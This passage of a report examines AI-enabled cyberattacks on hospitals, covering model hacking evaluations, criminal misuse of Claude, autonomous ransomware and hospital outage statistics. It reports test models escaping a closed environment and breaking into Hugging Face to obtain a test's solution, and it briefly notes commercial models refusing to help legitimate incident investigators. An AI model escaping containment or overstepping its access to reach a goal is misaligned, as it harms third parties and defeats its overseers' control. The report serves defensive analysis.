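The clearest measurement comes from July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 started with access to the network and completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its files by 27 July. TechInformed reported that the company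 later did so under a custom licence.

That was about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. The difference between one and three successes could easily be chance, so on this test the lag might be as short as three months. But the two agencies also set 41 tasks that measured whether a model could turn a software flaw into a full working exploit. The leading American models succeeded in 20 of them, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, succeeded in none.

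Kimi K3 was fairly close to the leading models on a small network with known weaknesses but far behind them on work that took more ingenuity. The agencies likewise concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The remaining gap gives some protection to hospitals that have kept up with their updates. But a model that its developer cannot switch off may already be able to successfully attack hospitals that are behind on updates, if nobody notices the attack in time.

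Open-weight models also moved closer to the leading closed ones during the year, according to a separate AISI analysis described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out.

KBY Technologies reports that AISI's work suggests open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months. If that lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched in mid-November 2026, open-weight models would match it between mid-March and mid-May 2027. That range is too precise to plan around, because the results for Kimi K3 show that the lag depends heavily on the skill. Open-weight models seem to be furthest behind in original research, the skill that set the Astra models apart. The NCSC's broader forecast, that open-weight models will probably match the capability seen in Zero Energy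 some time in 2027, is easier to defend.

In late November the NCSC said that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, so the attackers apparently did not need a model that could solve Zero Energy.

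## AI in real attacks: the 2025 extortion campaign and later cases

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the victims included healthcare, emergency services, government and religious organisations. Investigators usually have to reconstruct an attack from traces on the victim's computers, but Anthropic had evidence from the accounts the criminal used on its service. Anthropic banned those accounts when it discovered the operation.

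### The August 2025 report

Anthropic reported that some of the demands exceeded $500,000. The Japan Times (2025), which also drew on the company's findings, gave a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If every victim received a demand in that range, the demands totaled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

Claude did much of the work that a gang would normally divide among its members. It looked for targets, collected login details, helped break into networks and went through the stolen files. The criminal also let it make decisions, such as which data to take, how much to demand given the victim's finances, and how to word the threats. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would otherwise have needed a team.

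The case is good evidence that AI can save an attacker labour, but we can learn little from it about novices, because Anthropic describes this criminal as sophisticated. In another case from the same report, a person with only basic coding skills used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic believes this seller could not have written or repaired the essential parts without the model. That is real uplift for the seller, but the buyers gained less because they could already get working ransomware from other developers.

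### Stolen data and disrupted care

The criminal took records but did not lock the victims' systems, so this was data extortion. Doctors could presumably still open records and order blood tests, and the campaign is not a known case of AI disrupting patient care. It may still have harmed the people whose records were taken.

Data theft can still lead to a shutdown, because a hospital that detects an attack may switch off its own computers, as the University of New Mexico's health system did. Anthropic did not mention any such shutdown in its account of the 17 victims.

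Criminals also have other reasons to prefer theft. According to HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance staff, hospitals' better computer defences and more reliable backups have prompted a rise in attacks that only steal data. A hospital with good backups can refuse to pay for a decryption key, but backups don't help if criminals threaten to publish patients' records. AI probably strengthens this preference, because a model can find the damaging files among thousands of stolen ones much faster than a person can.

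### Criminal use in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases that follow the same pattern, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers took data from thousands of a supplier's customers. The Synnovis and Change Healthcare attacks were so disruptive because they hit shared suppliers of this kind, although the criminals in these later cases were after data.

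Some of these breaches took two or three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours on AISI's hardened range, and the models in Anthropic's cases were less capable, so the victims were presumably much easier targets than the range.

People still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results. Anthropic also found that a human directed every step of several of the most harmful operations, so the most automated ones were not necessarily the worst. This suggests that autonomy mostly affects how many attacks criminals can attempt, and that the harm from each attack depends more on whom they target and what they do once inside.

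Anthropic argues that AI has made each campaign cheaper while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so victims who were once barely worth the effort become profitable. It does not apply this argument to hospitals, but the argument is worrying for poorer and rural ones, which McGlave and colleagues found criminals have attacked less often. If gangs spared those hospitals partly because they were not worth the time, cheaper attacks would remove some of that protection. Rural patients have further to travel for care, so a shift towards small hospitals could raise the added risk per patient even if each attack disrupted fewer people.

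Healthcare appears only once in the report's cyber cases, as one of many sectors in which a Chinese-speaking espionage group targeted roughly fifty organisations. None of the cases involved locking a hospital's systems. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it can see only what happens on its own service, so the cases don't show how often criminals use AI or whom they usually attack.

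None of the attackers in these cyber cases used Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and none needed an entirely new method. Safeguards may have kept criminals from using the stronger models, or criminals may have found the weaker ones good enough. But at least one group tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days.

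### Ransomware attacks with signs of AI

Security companies have also found signs of AI in attacks by ransomware gangs. In early 2026, IBM researchers saw the group behind Interlock ransomware use a program, probably written by AI, to keep its access to a victim's network during an attack. AI apparently saved the gang some programming time but did not give it a better program. IBM's analysts called the program "mediocre", according to IT Brew (2026), though one expected the mediocrity to be temporary.

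Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported a more automated case in 2026. The HIPAA Journal's *AI Agent Conducts First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack* describes how an AI agent broke in, stole login details, spread through the network and locked files, all without human involvement. Sysdig's researchers believe it was the first attack of its kind. Paubox notes that the agent corrected its own mistakes but also seems to have made a claim that was not necessarily true.

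This case is important because it ended with locked files, the step that AISI's simulated attacks left out. If the reconstruction is right, a model has now carried out a real attack from entry to encryption. But it is a single case, and the victim does not appear to have been a hospital. We also can't tell from one success how many similar attempts failed, or how the agent would perform on a larger network whose defenders were watching.

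The attack on British schools in September 2026 was only partly automated. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, describes how an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of one group of schools and used it to reach others. According to Woollacott's summary in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026), a person seems to have chosen the objectives while an AI agent did the repetitive work, read the results and tried again after failures. Bitdefender had not investigated this mixture of human and AI work before.

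Bitdefender inferred this from the attacker's behaviour. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Moving to a new task took minutes. The attacker also made mistakes typical of a model relying on its training data without consulting the documentation.

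Nine retries are a small sample, and a well-prepared person with several alternatives ready to paste could work at a similar pace, but the mistakes make AI the more likely explanation. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model the attacker used, where it ran, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network.

Baciu suggests that a model is well suited to the fiddly work of connecting one network to another, because an attacker can do most of it by reading an error and trying again. Hospitals often share systems with their neighbours, so if AI makes it easier to spread from one organisation to the next, a single attack could expose more patients. Baciu adds that these connections are rare in normal use and easy to detect, which helps defenders who have set up an alert for them.

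### Has AI helped to disrupt a hospital?

Investigators do not appear to have publicly attributed any disruptive attack on a hospital to AI assistance. The attacks on healthcare organizations in the 2025 campaign come closest, but the criminal stole data and left the systems running.

People who advise American hospitals still mostly discuss AI-assisted attacks as a future danger. The American Hospital Association (2026) said in May that attackers might use AI throughout an attack, and pointed to a case that Anthropic documented in 2025 as the first "autonomous" one. An article in the Journal of AHIMA, published by an association for health records professionals, also warns of faster and more numerous ransomware attacks in the future.

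Criminals may well have reached that point already. At least some ransomware gangs now use AI, so at least one hospital's attacker in 2026 probably used a model for something. A gang might have used one to write an email or fix a program without the hospital knowing. The lack of a public case is therefore better evidence that AI has not yet radically changed these attacks than that criminals have not used it.

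### The Hugging Face intrusion

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that attackers could be using powerful AI models within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Within a month, AI models broke into part of a real company's network, although no criminal was involved.

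OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into live systems at Hugging Face to find the test's solution. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

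Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but only after the attacking models had reached some internal datasets and several of its login credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

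The intrusion is strong evidence that hacking ability carries over from simulations to real systems. Hugging Face's network was not designed as a solvable exercise, and its defenders did not know a test was under way. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, later failed to solve AISI's hardest range, so a model that fails there may still be able to do harm elsewhere. However, the unreleased model may have done the decisive work in this case. The models also had a large computing budget and reduced safeguards, which a criminal using a commercial service would not normally have. The intrusion did not involve an attempt to lock any systems, so it provides no direct evidence about hospital downtime.

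### What a survey of victims can establish

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported on a survey by the security company Semperis. The 84% figure does not measure the share of attacks in which AI played a part, so it does not show that the few cases investigators have described are a tiny fraction of all AI-assisted attacks.

According to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026), the 84% combines two groups. 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited their organisation's AI systems. An attacker who manipulates a company's chatbot may not have used AI to do it, so the relevant figure is 40%, less than half of the combined total.

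The two percentages also add up to exactly 84, which is the correct combined total only if nobody belonged to both groups. Perhaps respondents could choose only one answer. If they could choose both, and the two experiences were unrelated, about 66% would have reported at least one.

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* also conflates victims with attacks. It states that 84% of attacks used AI in some way, but 69% of respondents said that criminals had targeted them more than once in the past year. A company that suffered three attacks and thought AI had played a part in one would count as a victim of an AI-based attack, even though two of its three attacks would not have involved AI.

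The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. THE Journal notes that it included only organisations where at least one ransomware attack had disrupted business. This leaves out attacks that failed early, so even accurate answers to the question about AI would apply only to victims whose business was disrupted.

A larger problem is that many respondents may not have known the answer. The 44% could rest on good evidence, because an organisation can check its own records to see whether someone misused its AI system. For the 40%, most victims would have had to guess from clues such as the speed of the attack, unusually fluent messages or odd-looking code. A skilled criminal can produce the first two without AI, and few victims would have the expertise to interpret the third. Bitdefender's researchers studied the school attack in detail and still presented their conclusion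 as an interpretation of the attacker's behaviour, so hundreds of ordinary IT departments are unlikely to have had grounds for more certainty.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) reports that 65% of surveyed ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. To know this, a victim would have to know both that the attacker used AI and how the attack would have gone without it.

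Both companies sell security products, and Semperis specialises in protecting and restoring the systems that control who can log in. Both benefit if customers believe that attacks are becoming more dangerous. The answers may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to check the exact wording of the questions before relying on the results. The surveys are decent evidence that many security staff believe they have faced attacks that used AI, but not of how often those staff are right.

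Even an accurate figure for the share of attacks that use AI would not show how many attacks AI had caused. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that criminals use AI in 84 of 100 attacks, but only to save an hour's typing in each. They might have carried out all 100 anyway. If they instead used AI in ten attacks that they could not have carried out without it, AI would have added ten attacks. The second situation would be worse for hospitals, even though a survey would find much more AI use in the first.

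### Why AI use is hard to see

A victim's computers record what an attacker did, and AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the speed and autonomy of the Hugging Face intrusion were new but the methods were not. An investigator who finds a familiar method has no particular reason to suspect that AI was involved. Much of the help also comes earlier, when a criminal researches targets or writes a program, and that work leaves no trace on the victim's network.

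Hugging Face was unusually well placed to investigate because it knows AI models better than almost any hospital could and had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but it could not tell which model the agent used. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, but neither was correct. The public learned which model was responsible only when OpenAI came forward five days later.

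Developers can see much more, as the 2025 campaign showed, but criminals can hide from them too. Anthropic found attackers using AI accounts they had stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared to come from the accounts' owners. One political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access. A developer may also see an attack on a network but be unable to tell what happened to the victim, especially if it bans the account partway through.

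The data on hospital attacks has a different gap, since it may not show whether the attackers used AI. The University of Minnesota team's database relies on public sources such as letters to patients, and a hospital has little reason to mention the attacker's use of AI in such a letter, even if it knows. It is also unlikely to know, because during an outage its staff put restoring the pharmacy and the laboratory ahead of investigating how the criminals wrote their software. The entries might look the same whether AI had helped with a tenth of the attacks or half of them.

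Researchers could look for indirect signs of AI use, such as gangs taking less time between breaking in and locking systems, or the same few people attacking many more organisations at once. Researchers would learn more from these signs than from asking victims, but criminals can also speed up by buying better access or reusing old programs. To establish that AI made a particular attack possible, an investigator would ideally compare the hospital's records with the AI developer's record of what the attacker asked the model to do. The developer has no such record if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

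## How often hospitals are hit, and how well they can withstand it

If AI is making attacks on hospitals more common, the number of hospitals that lose access to their computer systems should eventually show the increase, even when nobody can tell whether a particular attacker used AI. Several small American hospitals lost access to theirs in the second half of 2026.

### Four small hospitals in 2026

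Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri, which has 10 beds and is the only hospital in its county, shut down its networks on 14 August. It lost access to its health records and could no longer send scans to radiologists, so ambulances took some trauma and critical patients elsewhere. Most systems came back within a week, but the records software took two weeks, and the hospital kept diverting ambulances until 28 August, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). That same day, a group called Wallstreet published files that it said came from the hospital. By mid-September the hospital had confirmed the outage and an investigation with FBI help, but it had not confirmed ransomware or data theft.

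The chief executive of Community Medical Center, a 24-bed hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, said that intruders had damaged parts of its network over a weekend in mid-October. The emergency room stayed open but diverted critical patients, again because the hospital had trouble sending scans to radiologists. Staff worked on paper while the hospital installed an entirely new network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). The chief executive expected slower service for much of the following week, and two days after the weekend the hospital had not announced a date for full recovery. Local news named the Qilin ransomware group as the attacker, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

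Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California confirmed a cyber incident on 9 November and said it had taken systems offline to investigate. The known effects on care were small. Its pharmacy could not process prescriptions for part of the day and had a large backlog by the afternoon. Phone service soon returned, but it was unclear the next day how far the other systems had recovered, according to *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (Topping, 2026). An extortion group claims to hold patient and staff records, but nobody has verified the claim.

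Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in New Hampshire, has had the longest outage. It noticed network problems on 8 November and was diverting ambulances by the next morning. It cancelled major elective surgery and postponed non-urgent laboratory tests and scans, but continued emergency surgery (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). On 16 November the hospital confirmed a "cyber incident" and hoped to restore cancelled services by the end of the month. It missed that date, and on 1 December it said only that it had restored some smaller programs (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*). Federal law enforcement is investigating, but the hospital has not publicly described the incident as ransomware.

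The outage has also strained Cheshire Medical Center in nearby Keene, which received more patients from the first days and asked ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could. More than three weeks later, Monadnock was still on diversion and Cheshire was asking crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). The loss of just 25 beds was enough to affect Cheshire, whereas the group attacked in San Diego handled a quarter of its region's inpatient stays.

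These hospitals have too few inpatients for the added risk to cause many deaths among them. If all ten of Cedar County's beds had been full when the outage began, and the Medicare study's increase of 1.3 percentage points applied to every patient, the expected number of extra deaths would have been 0.13. But Cedar County treated 170 emergency patients during the disruption and admitted only 12 people. The greater danger is probably to someone near such a hospital who has a stroke or a car crash and needs a scan that it can't get read.

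### How many attacks disrupt care

The Health Management Academy, an American health industry group, counted 65 cyberattacks that are publicly known to have disrupted care at American hospitals between January 2022 and the end of September 2026, a little over one a month (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). Staff switched to paper in 58 of the attacks, and hospitals postponed treatment in 28 and diverted ambulances in 26.

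The other regular counts measure different things. The security company Emsisoft counts ransomware attacks on health systems, which are groups of hospitals under one owner. Becker's Hospital Review gives Emsisoft's figures in *Health system ransomware attacks surge in ’24*. The FBI counts complaints from victims, and its latest totals are in the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

| What each group counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
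|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Management Academy: attacks that publicly disrupted hospital care | 11 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 8 (to September) |
| Emsisoft: ransomware attacks on health systems | 25 | 46 | 85 | – | – |
| FBI: ransomware complaints from healthcare | – | – | 238 | 460 | – |
| FBI: ransomware complaints from all victims | – | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 | – |

In 2024 Emsisoft's count nearly doubled while the Academy's fell by more than a third. Both can be right, because an attack may lock some office computers without delaying treatment, or may delay treatment without making the news. The Academy relies on news coverage and hospitals' own statements, so it misses unreported disruptions. It also excludes attacks on suppliers, such as the one on Change Healthcare.

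The FBI's numbers are larger because "healthcare" covers far more than hospitals. They are also incomplete because they count only the attacks that victims choose to report to the FBI, which are a small fraction of all ransomware activity, according to The Record.

Hospitals must also report breaches to the federal government's register, but only when an attack compromises patient data. A hospital that shuts down for two weeks but loses no records need not appear there. The Academy found that as many as one in five attacks on hospitals and other care providers were missing from the register. Breach reports rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to 776. According to the American Hospital Association, the register has recorded more than 3,200 hacking incidents since 2020, affecting 574 million people. That is more than the US population, so many people must have been affected more than once.

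Another way to count attacks is to read the sites where gangs name their victims. Ransom-ISAC found 1,592 posts about healthcare organisations between 2023 and 2025, or about 530 a year. It counted an organisation again each time another gang named it. Each post is also only a criminal's claim, like the one about Ridgecrest.

The Academy's count is the most relevant to patients, and the long-run increase appears surprisingly small. The University of Minnesota team found 82 ransomware attacks involving hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and nearly three quarters of them disrupted care. That is about ten disruptive attacks a year, compared with almost 14 in the Academy's data. The two groups used different sources, and the Academy also counts attacks without ransomware, so the real increase could be smaller or larger.

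The number of hospitals affected varies much more than the number of attacks. Of the Academy's 65 attacks, 21 hit at least two hospitals, and one in May 2024 took health records offline at roughly 140. The total is therefore at least 224 hospitals, or about 1% a year of the 4,531 general hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied. Without the May 2024 attack, the rate would be at least 0.4% a year. The rate in the Minnesota data, which cover the earlier years, is 0.6%.

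### Has the rise of AI made attacks more frequent?

Ransomware complaints to the FBI from healthcare rose by 93% in 2025, while complaints from everyone else rose by 8%. AI does not easily explain this difference, because it would help criminals attack law firms and factories as much as hospitals. One criminal did use Claude to extort at least 17 organisations that year. The FBI also received about 22,000 complaints involving AI, but these cover every kind of internet crime.

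Other counts don't show the same jump as the FBI's. Comparitech, which collects reports of ransomware attacks, recorded 293 attacks on hospitals, clinics and other care providers in the first nine months of 2025, about the same as a year earlier. The quarterly number had been falling since the end of 2024. Attacks on other healthcare businesses, such as billing companies and drug makers, rose by 30%. The Academy's count of disruptions was also flat in 2025. So at least part of the FBI's increase may come from more victims reporting, or from more attacks on organisations that don't treat patients.

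The models that can complete a long simulated attack alone arrived only in April 2026. The Academy recorded eight disruptions in the first nine months of that year, compared with the nine expected at 2025's rate of one a month. If the rate had doubled from April, the expected number would have been 15, and the chance of recording eight or fewer would have been about 4%. If the rate had risen by half, the expected number would have been 12, and that chance would have been about 16%. This is fairly good evidence against a doubling before October, but a substantial increase is still possible. Some attacks from the summer may also come to light later.

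At least four more cases that the Academy might count occurred in October and November, at Falls City, Ridgecrest, Monadnock and the University of New Mexico. At the average rate since 2022, four or more cases would occur in about one in five two-month periods, so this is not yet a sign of anything unusual. However, the rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the NCSC began around September, so the counts for late 2026 and 2027 will be a much better test than those available now.

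### Which hospitals criminals attack

Ransomware attacks rarely hit the smallest rural hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Small "critical access" hospitals made up 30.5% of the unattacked hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied but only 6.1% of the attacked ones. Criminals hit about ten of some 1,340 critical access hospitals in those six years, or 0.7%, compared with nearly 5% of all other hospitals.

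Attacked hospitals were more likely than other hospitals to be profitable (77.1% vs. 69.8%) and less likely to be nonprofit (77.3% vs. 86.0%). They were about equally likely to belong to a larger group. Their technology was no less advanced, but a hospital can have an excellent health records system and a badly protected network, so weak security may still have made some hospitals more likely to be attacked.

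Cedar County, Community Medical Center and Monadnock are all critical access hospitals, as one would expect if AI had made small victims worth attacking, but this is weak evidence so far. The older data include about ten critical access hospitals, so at most about ten of the 74 attacks, or roughly one in seven, affected one. In 2026, at least three of about a dozen disruptions did, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Large hospitals are still victims. In August, AHA (2026) said that the Medusa ransomware group had claimed an attack on a major trauma center that year.

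Ransomware disrupts care at rural hospitals about as much as at urban ones. In *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), the Minnesota team compared Medicare patient numbers at hospitals in the first week of an attack with those at hospitals not under attack.

| Fall in the first week | Rural hospitals | Urban hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | 14.7% | 16.9% |
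| Outpatient visits | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| Emergency room visits | 10.0% | 19.3% |

Admissions recovered within two or three weeks in both groups. Emergency visits fell only about half as much at rural hospitals, perhaps because the next working hospital was so much further away. A rural patient has to choose between a long journey and a hospital that can't look up their records. The smaller fall in visits may mean that more rural patients were treated by staff working without their usual systems, so it isn't evidence that rural patients are safer.

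Lost outpatient work also reduces a hospital's revenue, and the Minnesota researchers expect that loss to matter more at rural hospitals. *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the credit rating agency Fitch linked cyberattacks to financial stress and to the credit ratings of vulnerable providers. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, which could leave a weak hospital with less money to replace the equipment that made it vulnerable.

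### How long hospitals take to recover

The University of New Mexico's hospitals were fully working again about two days after their attack on 26 October. Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that they paid no ransom and that the gang that claimed the attack posted several apologies. Monadnock was still restoring its systems after 24 days. New Mexico may have recovered faster because the attackers got less far before it unplugged its computers, rather than because the larger organisation was better prepared.

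Even large health systems can be slow to recover. Ten facilities of AnMed, a South Carolina health system, were still closed a week after a cyberattack in the summer of 2026. *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026) quotes an expert who considers long recoveries a problem across the industry.

In a survey of victims reported by HIPAA Journal, 53% of the healthcare organisations attacked took between a day and a week to return fully to normal, and another 31% took between a week and a month. The Minnesota team's average of 15.8 days is longer, partly because it covers only attacks known to have disrupted care, and because a few very long outages raise the average. Long outages matter most for patients. If two hospitals of the same size go down, one for three days and the other for 27, the second accounts for nine tenths of the patient-days without normal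 systems.

Backups shorten an outage only if they cover everything the hospital needs to restart. In the same survey, 78% of victims said attackers had compromised the systems that control who can log in, but only 61% kept a dedicated backup of the most common of these systems. If both figures refer to the same organisations, at least 17% lost control of their logins and had no dedicated backup. Such a hospital may have a perfect copy of its health records and still be unable to let staff open them. The survey's advice to buy more protection comes from Semperis, which sells this kind of backup, but the point about logins is sound. The figures don't show how many hospitals have rehearsed a full restoration, which would be a better measure of readiness than owning a backup.

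Staff also need practice in working without computers. A report described in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) recommends that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major blazes, even if they expect attacks to be rare. If a hospital's risk of an attack is 0.6% to 1% a year, a nurse who works for 40 years has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of working through at least one.

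### Old equipment and small budgets

The main federal study of American hospitals' defences is the health department's 2023 *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative Landscape Analysis*. It found that 96% of hospitals were running some software or operating systems that had known weaknesses and were no longer supported by the maker, including in medical devices. It also found that 89% scanned their networks for weaknesses at least every three months. Most hospitals therefore had flaws they couldn't fix despite scanning regularly.

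The 96% includes both hospitals with one old analyser in a locked-down part of the network and hospitals whose whole emergency department runs on obsolete computers. Still, it shows that almost no hospital can solve the problem by installing updates faster. When a manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the hospital may have to replace the machine, and a scanner can cost more than a small hospital's yearly spending on security.

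McGlave and colleagues cite a 2021 industry survey in which the average hospital put less than 10% of its technology budget into security. A low share doesn't prove that hospitals spend too little, but it matters more at small hospitals, because a round-the-clock security team costs about as much for 25 beds as for 250. Rural areas also have too few technology staff to hire. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) reports that experts blame the crisis on funding constraints, failures of regulation and the merging of hospitals into larger groups. A larger owner can pay for better security, but if it connects all its hospitals to the same systems, one attack can disrupt 140 of them.

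### Whether hospitals gain from the same AI

AI models that can help criminals find software flaws can also help defenders find and fix them, so AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had a comparable model. OpenAI has a scheme for vetted security staff, called Trusted Access for Cyber.

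Hospitals would benefit from such schemes mainly through their suppliers. A hospital writes very little of the software it runs, so even with the best model it could often only report a flaw to the manufacturer and wait for a fix. If the makers of health records software, laboratory systems and scanners have access, every hospital that uses their products benefits, including small hospitals that have never heard of the scheme. A scheme that admits large software companies but leaves out the makers of specialised medical equipment would help hospitals much less.

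In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter with dozens of others, warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals were among the institutions at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. The warning fits the evidence from testing, though some signatories sell both the models and the defences. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the ability seen in the Zero Energy test in 2027. If that is right, hospitals have perhaps a year before criminals can run such a model without safeguards, and many hospitals would need longer to replace old equipment.

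The British government has tested how much defenders can find in a short time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to search their own publicly available code. They made 407 findings, some of them critical. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. The staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

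The price excludes staff time, although staff did much of the work. The models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and some of the 407 were already known and covered by other protections. The Centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Unlike hospitals, the organisations in the trial owned the code and could change it themselves. A second phase will extend to code that is not public, which is closer to what hospitals run.

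The Centre also found that which model people used mattered less than how they used it, because many models just below the best scanned code about as well. This should help suppliers that can't get into a restricted scheme. It could also help criminals, but they have to turn a flaw into a working attack, and open-weight models were still far behind at that in July 2026.

Finding software flaws faster helps a hospital only if it can install the fixes fast enough. In an invented example, suppliers issue 40 fixes a month and a hospital can test and install all 40. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they issue 100 fixes a month, the hospital falls behind by 60 a month and has 720 waiting after a year. Criminals can also learn from each fix that there was a flaw, and AI can help them work out what it was. A hospital that was keeping up could therefore become easier to attack for a time,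 even as suppliers make the software safer.

The effect is better for software that the supplier hosts and updates, since the hospital gets the fixes without doing anything. It is also better for new products, because a flaw found before release never reaches a hospital. A hospital with a backlog can install the most urgent fixes first, and AI could help it choose them. But none of this helps with a machine whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and nearly every hospital has at least one such machine.

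Small hospitals might gain more from using AI to watch their networks. They can't afford someone to read alerts overnight, and a model that did this well could stop an attack during the hours when the best attacking models are still working through the network. Nobody has yet published a trial of this in a hospital. A false alarm could also do harm, because the system might disconnect a computer that a patient's treatment depends on.

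### Rules for hospitals

In 2023 McGlave and colleagues thought American hospitals would soon face minimum security requirements. The health department proposed some at the end of 2024, in a revision of the security rule for patient data. The proposal would require hospitals to keep written plans for restoring important systems within 72 hours and to install updates for critical flaws within 15 days of their release. In late summer 2026, HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks* still described new federal requirements as looming, which suggests the proposal had not taken effect.

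If a hospital could recover in 72 hours, far fewer patients would be exposed to an attack. Cedar County needed two weeks to recover, and Monadnock needed more than three. But a written plan does not provide spare computers or people to install them, and Community Medical Center had to get some of its replacement machines from a hospital group in Lincoln. Money and shared technical staff would probably help the smallest hospitals more than a 72-hour deadline would.

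The European Commission's plan for hospital cybersecurity, published in January 2025, relies more on helping hospitals than on imposing new duties. It proposes a support centre at the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning service and vouchers for small providers to spend on security. Its effect will depend on what national governments pay for.

Britain has focused on reducing the criminals' income. In July 2025 the government said it would go ahead with a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including the NHS. Gangs that choose their victims would have less reason to attack hospitals if they believed hospitals could not pay. Gangs that use whatever access they can buy might not realise a victim was a hospital until they were already inside its network, and those that steal data could still sell or publish it.

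Under a ban on ransom payments, a hospital with no usable backup would lose its last way of getting its data back. But paying may save less time than it seems to. Düsseldorf University Hospital got its decryption key for free and still needed nearly two weeks to recover its systems.

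## A quantitative model of AI and ransomware, applied to hospitals

Hospitals can't use counts of past attacks to predict how many to expect once criminals have better AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate this. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, two of them ransomware, and measures the harm in dollars a year. None of the scenarios is specifically about hospitals, but both ransomware scenarios include healthcare among their targets. The model's estimates of how often attacks succeed can therefore be combined with estimates of how many patients die when they do.

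### From a world without AI to a world with it

The model calculates the yearly loss from four factors:

**loss per year = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

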